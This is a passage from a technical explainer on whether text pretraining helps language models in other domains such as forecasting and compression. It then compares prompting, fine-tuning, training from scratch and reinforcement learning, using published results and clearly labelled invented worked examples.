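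On 13 datasets with two error measures each, at least one of these three simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. This count favors the simpler versions because each system had three rivals. If all four versions were equally good, a simpler one would come first in about 19.5 of the 26 comparisons by chance. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that the language model neither helped nor hurt.

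The 26 out of 26 result for Time-LLM is also less certain than it looks. Tan and colleagues reran the published code and got higher errors than the original paper had. The squared errors that the original paper reported are lower than those of all three simpler versions on six of the eight datasets that both papers used. The rerun is the fairer comparison because everything else stayed the same, but Time-LLM may be sensitive to details of its training.

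The difference in training time is clearer. On one weather dataset, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions took about two minutes. Tan and colleagues also gave CALF's language model random weights and trained it on the series. In 16 comparisons between four versions, this randomly initialized version came first 8 times, and the fine-tuned pretrained version came first 3 times. With only a tenth of the training data, where a good prior should help most, Time-LLM did about as well as its version without a language model, and CALF usually did worse than its own.

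These experiments show that a system containing a language model can forecast well even when the language model contributes nothing. They do not refute Gruver and colleagues, who added no trained parts and gave the model the numbers as text.

Studies from 2026 are more favourable to language models. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model, with the same architecture trained from scratch on time series. The pretrained model converged faster, apparently because it already represented periodic patterns. Training the same architecture from scratch is the right control, but faster training is a weaker benefit than a lower final error. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also defends language models, and finds that systems trained on series from many sources beat those trained on one dataset in more than 70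 percent of tasks from familiar domains. That comparison tests the variety of the series, so it does not isolate the effect of text.

### The results side by side

The table shows the main comparisons. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for file size and error. For CIFAR-10, the specialist is the ordinary image classifier that Gowda and colleagues used as their baseline. The forecasting figures are CALF's averages over eight datasets, and the specialist is CALF without its language model.

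| Test | Text-trained model | Same network, no text | Specialist method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 77.7% | 77.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 one pixel at a time, accuracy | 67.8% | 62.0% | – |
| ListOps, accuracy | 56.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Protein folds, frozen network, accuracy | 12.7% | 9.3% | 12% |
| Image patches, compressed size | 48.0% | – | 58.5% |
| 8-bit speech, compressed size | 21.0% | – | 30.3% |
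| 16-bit speech, compressed size | 61.0% | – | 57.5% |
| Time series, average absolute error | 0.403 | 0.399 | 0.400 |

Text pretraining mostly helped when the model could learn little from the new domain. In the compression tests, the model had only the preceding bytes to learn from. The protein task has about 12,000 training examples, roughly ten for each of 1,195 kinds of fold, and most of the network was frozen. When researchers trained the whole network on tens of thousands of images, starting from random weights usually worked as well. In Hernandez and colleagues' transfer law for Python, the relative value of pretraining also falls as domain data grows. The one-pixel version of CIFAR-10 is an exception, and Rothermel and colleagues leave open which features of a task make pretraining useful.

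Beating a random start is a weak test, as the specialist column shows. Both versions of GPT-2 were about 17 points behind an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-10. On protein folds, an older kind of recurrent network trained from scratch came within a point of frozen GPT-2.

### Models pretrained on the domain itself

Developers can also get a prior for sound or time series by pretraining on that kind of data. Long and colleagues trained a decoder-only transformer with 90 million parameters on raw audio. It compressed the 16-bit speech to 47.4 percent of its size, compared with 57.5 percent for FLAC and 61.0 percent for the text-trained Llama 2, which is almost 80 times larger. A single model trained on all their audio collections compressed about as well as separate models for each collection. At 24 bits, however, FLAC compressed better than even the audio models.

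*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) tested how broadly such priors apply. Small transformers trained on the raw bytes of text, images and audio compressed new audio to 49 percent of its original size, compared with 54 percent for FLAC. Training on more kinds of data only slightly worsened compression of each one. But the models could not beat standard compressors on a kind of data missing from their training data, so any broad transfer from text probably requires much larger models.

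In 2024, Das and colleagues at Google released TimesFM, a decoder-only transformer for time series with about 200 million parameters. They pretrained it on roughly 100 billion data points, and it forecasts new series without further training. On one of the collections that Gruver and colleagues had used, TimesFM had a lower average error than their method with GPT-3, which is hundreds of times larger.

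Hollmann and colleagues (2025) did something similar for tables with TabPFN. They generated millions of artificial tables from random cause-and-effect rules and trained a transformer to fill in a missing column. Given a real table, TabPFN uses the complete rows as examples and predicts the missing values without changing its parameters. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the usual methods based on decision trees, even when those methods had been tuned for hours.

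TabPFN resembles the learner that has seen many differently bent coins. It was trained only on small learning problems, so it had to learn to adapt to a new table. Text provides such practice only by accident, but it also contains knowledge that numerical data cannot supply. For example, a language model can read a note that a shop will close for repairs next week, unlike a forecaster trained on sales figures. Tan and colleagues likewise expect language models to be most useful when a task combines time series with text.

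## Choose between prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch

A developer with a domain dataset and a pretrained model can put examples in the prompt, fine-tune the model, or train a new one on the domain data alone. The best choice depends on the domain, the amount of data and the cost of running the model, so trying each option on small parts of the dataset is usually a better guide than published results.

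### A learning curve for each option

The developer first sets aside a test set, and a separate validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate. All records from the same patient or document belong in the same split.

The next step is to try each option on subsets of increasing size, for example 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, with settings tuned for each option and size. Repeating the smaller runs with different random subsets shows how noisy the results are. If each subset is about three times the size of the last, one set of the smaller runs takes about half as much compute as the largest run.

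Suppose we fit curves for reducible loss against the number of examples, n, and get 8n^(−0.35) for training from scratch, 0.8n^(−0.15) for fine-tuning and 0.5n^(−0.05) for putting the examples in the prompt. These numbers are invented. The prompt has room for only 1,000 examples.

| Examples | Prompting | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
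| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning and training from scratch perform equally well when 8n^(−0.35) = 0.8n^(−0.15). Dividing gives n^0.20 = 10, so n = 100,000. Similarly, the curves for prompting and fine-tuning cross where n^0.10 = 1.6, at about 110 examples. A developer with 20,000 examples should therefore fine-tune, while one who expects to have 500,000 should consider training from scratch. If a model pretrained on data from the same domain exists, the comparison should include a curve for it too.

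If the curves cross beyond the largest subset, the crossing point is an extrapolation, so the developer should check the curves against a subset left out of the fit before relying on it.

### Adding the costs

Suppose the pretrained model has 8 billion parameters and the model trained from scratch has 100 million, so the small model takes 1/80 as much compute to run. If the developer would accept a loss 0.05 nats higher to save that compute, training from scratch becomes the better choice at about 28,000 examples instead of 100,000. The threshold would also fall to about 28,000 if the fine-tuned model's loss levelled off 0.05 nats above the small model's.

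Prompting needs no training, but the model must process the examples again for every query. For a model with N parameters, this takes 2N operations per token, while three passes of fine-tuning take 18N, so fine-tuning on the same examples uses less total compute after nine queries. Many systems can store the results of processing a shared prompt, which removes most of the repeated computation.

The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of cost. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* compares two ways of arranging a network's layers. The company's own design needed 3 percent more operations but 18 percent less time to match the alternative's loss, so time is the better measure for a developer who pays by the hour.

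The cost of data also matters. In the example, switching from prompting to fine-tuning at 1,000 examples lowers the loss by 0.07. Collecting 9,000 more examples lowers it by another 0.08, but probably costs far more if experts have to label them.

### Prompting with many examples

Prompting is the quickest option to try, and long context windows now allow far more examples than the 10 to 100 used in the GPT-3 experiments. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and saw large gains on many tasks, including translation into languages with little text online. With enough examples, the model could follow labels that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. They also found that next-token loss was an unreliable guide to task performance, so developers who care about accuracy should plot it directly.

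Bertsch and colleagues, also in 2024, found that accuracy on text classification kept rising with up to about 2,000 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning needed more data to do well, but sometimes overtook prompting once it had enough. The researchers concluded that most of the gain came from the model finding examples similar to the query, and little from learning the task as a whole. If so, selecting the most similar examples for each query could provide much of the benefit with a far shorter prompt.

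More examples do not always help. In one of the earlier studies, performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Tasks that combine several skills are also difficult. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that the model has to recognize the combination and match each skill to the right step.

### Fine-tuning all or part of a model

Fine-tuning can change every parameter or only a few. LoRA, a common resource-efficient method, freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Prompt tuning places vectors before the input, where a few-shot prompt would have written examples, and trains only those vectors.

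Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared all three methods on translation and summarization, using models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the law

L = A/(X^α · D^β) + E

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and X is either model size or the amount of pretraining data. Because the law multiplies the two effects, ten times more fine-tuning data removes the same share of the reducible error at every model size. The table gives that share, calculated from the fitted exponents.

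| Task | All parameters | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 29% | 17% | 11% |
| English–Chinese translation | 28% | 6% | 3% |
| Summarization in four languages | 18% | 7% | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat larger sets, and full fine-tuning, which trains all parameters, for millions. The dataset size at which one method overtakes another varied greatly between tasks. It is also less certain than it looks on the fitted curves. The team tested LoRA and prompt tuning on at most 100,000 examples and full fine-tuning on at least that many, so every crossing depends on extending at least one curve beyond its data. The fitted floors are also a reason for caution, because on all three tasks the floor was higher for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, even though full fine-tuning could reach any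 solution that LoRA can.

Enlarging LoRA's matrices brought almost no improvement. A larger base model helped more than a longer-trained one. For full fine-tuning on English–German, doubling the model's size removed 30 percent of the reducible error, while doubling the pretraining data removed 14 percent. The second figure may be too high because it came from unfinished checkpoints instead of complete shorter runs, which makes short pretraining look worse than it is.

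Full fine-tuning usually made the models worse at learning from examples in the prompt, while the two methods that use fewer resources preserved most of that ability. This matters if the developer needs one model for several jobs.

### When the base model has trained for too long

Developers over-train small models to make them cheap to run, and others often fine-tune these models. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining could make OLMo-1B perform worse after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored only as well on some tests as one pretrained on half as much text. When they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not lower its score on that task, but it made the model lose more of its other abilities.

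They also pretrained a model with 30 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on six datasets. Even when they tuned the learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened task performance for two of the datasets and raised the loss on ordinary web text for four. Tuning the rate did reduce the harm compared with a high fixed rate.

They explain the decline with a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data before the weaker ones. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but later changes to the parameters can damage what was learned. If random changes raise the loss by 0.5σ for each learned pattern, a pattern of strength 2 first lowers the loss by 4 and then raises it by 1, while one of strength 0.2 lowers it by 0.04 and then raises it by 0.10. Longer pretraining adds more of these weak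 patterns.

Later work suggests the pretraining recipe is partly responsible. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the problem to the decay of the learning rate, which makes a model's predictions more sensitive to small changes in its parameters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), an optimizer designed to reduce this sensitivity delayed the decline in models with 60 million parameters. Shorter decay phases also helped. The decline does not occur in every case. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models of ten sizes, and at each size the better-pretrained checkpoints stayed ahead after fine-tuning.

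If a small model's developer has published earlier checkpoints, it is worth fine-tuning one or two of them as well as the last.

### Reinforcement learning as another way to use a base model

Fine-tuning needs good answers to imitate, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. In a common version, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the problem's average. If 4 attempts succeed and score 1 each, and the other 12 fail and score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

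Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out whether the results are predictable. They fitted the share of held-out mathematics problems solved, R, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is training compute, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended to 100,000 put the ceiling at 0.645. The actual run levelled off near 0.65.

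A power law with a ceiling closes a constant share of the remaining gap with each fourfold increase in compute, while an S-curve closes a smaller share at first. For example, with R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.645, B = 1.7 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, an S-curve closes 45 percent of the gap between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, 83 percent of what remains with the next fourfold increase, and 90 percent with the one after that. The two forms become the same at high compute, but a power law fitted to the slow early part of the S-curve gets the ceiling wrong. On the real run, the fitted power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the team left out more of the early data.

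The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the final recipe varied by only about 0.015. Some recipes that led at small budgets had lower ceilings, so the early leader may not be the best choice for a larger run.

The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, on problems of the same kind as those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, made forecasts over a similar range and also tested other kinds of problems. Their predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Performance in one of their two runs kept rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, while in the other it levelled off as an S-curve predicts. Microsoft AI also reports straight-line gains over thousands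 of steps. The middle of an S-curve looks straight on this scale, so such gains do not rule out a ceiling.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its reinforcement-trained version at 128 attempts.

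An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Success per attempt, easy problem | Success per attempt, hard problem | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

Training made the model much better at the easy problem and nearly eliminated a rare solution to the hard one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, within 64 attempts, the base model could solve all 29 problems that training had apparently fixed, although longer training modestly improved reasoning. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead in factual recall narrows steadily as the number of attempts approaches 256, so training seems mainly to make known facts easier to retrieve.

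One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. Several of these studies use the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another language model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this test, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But guessing does not explain all of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 hard school mathematics problems that it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Their sample is small, and the automatic judge used by Wen, Liu and colleagues may favour the tidier reasoning of trained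 models.

Other results depend on the task. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised the success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent on a planning puzzle, but lowered it on the AIME from one year. They also found that 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model. This is weak evidence that the strategies are new, because a strategy the base model uses in 5 percent of attempts has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16.

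Studies disagree most about whether models can learn to combine skills they already have. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles and use solution structures absent from their training. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed to combine them, and scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training extended two-step combinations to longer ones, but only if the earlier fine-tuning data had included some combinations.

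*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Three small models learned to rotate a string of digits and to add three to its first digit, but not to do both together. Reinforcement learning on mixed problems then failed to improve two of them. The third rose from zero to 48 percent, and it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once beforehand. After fine-tuning on 100 worked combinations, one of the models that had failed got 6 percent right, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore helped only when a model could already produce an occasional complete solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also notes that ordinary training gets no signal from problems slightly too hard for the model.

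These are toy tasks, but they suggest an inexpensive check. Before paying for reinforcement learning, the developer can have the base model attempt a few hundred of the training problems 64 times each. If the model almost never succeeds, the developer should first fine-tune it on worked solutions.

### Four common errors

A comparison of these options is most likely to give the wrong answer when a baseline is untuned. One sign of this is that an option's best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tested, so a better rate may lie outside the range. Another is that the developer tuned the favoured option and ran the others with default settings. Frozen GPT-2 appeared to beat training from scratch until other researchers tuned the learning rates.

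Leaked test data inflates a model's test score. If the pretraining data included the test items, the pretrained model will score surprisingly well before any domain training and gain little from more examples. Its score should also drop on reworded test items, or on items written after its training data was collected. If the domain's own training set contains near-copies of test items, even the model trained from scratch will have an inflated score, and removing the copies will raise its loss.

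Any two points determine a power law exactly, so a curve fitted to only two data sizes can be wrong even though it fits perfectly. In the invented example, if the developer tests only 1,000 and 2,000 examples and the from-scratch loss at 2,000 is wrong by 3 percent, the estimated crossing moves from 100,000 examples to about 44,000 or 350,000, depending on the direction of the error. With tests at 100 and 10,000 examples, the same error at the larger size moves it only to 80,000 or 126,000. Testing a third and fourth size would show whether the points follow a power law.

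Comparing loss per token between models with different tokenizers can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a pretrained model splits 1,000 characters of test text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 1.2 nats per token, while a new model with its own tokenizer splits them into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.4. The new model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 280 nats and the pretrained model's is 300. When two models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters makes their losses comparable.
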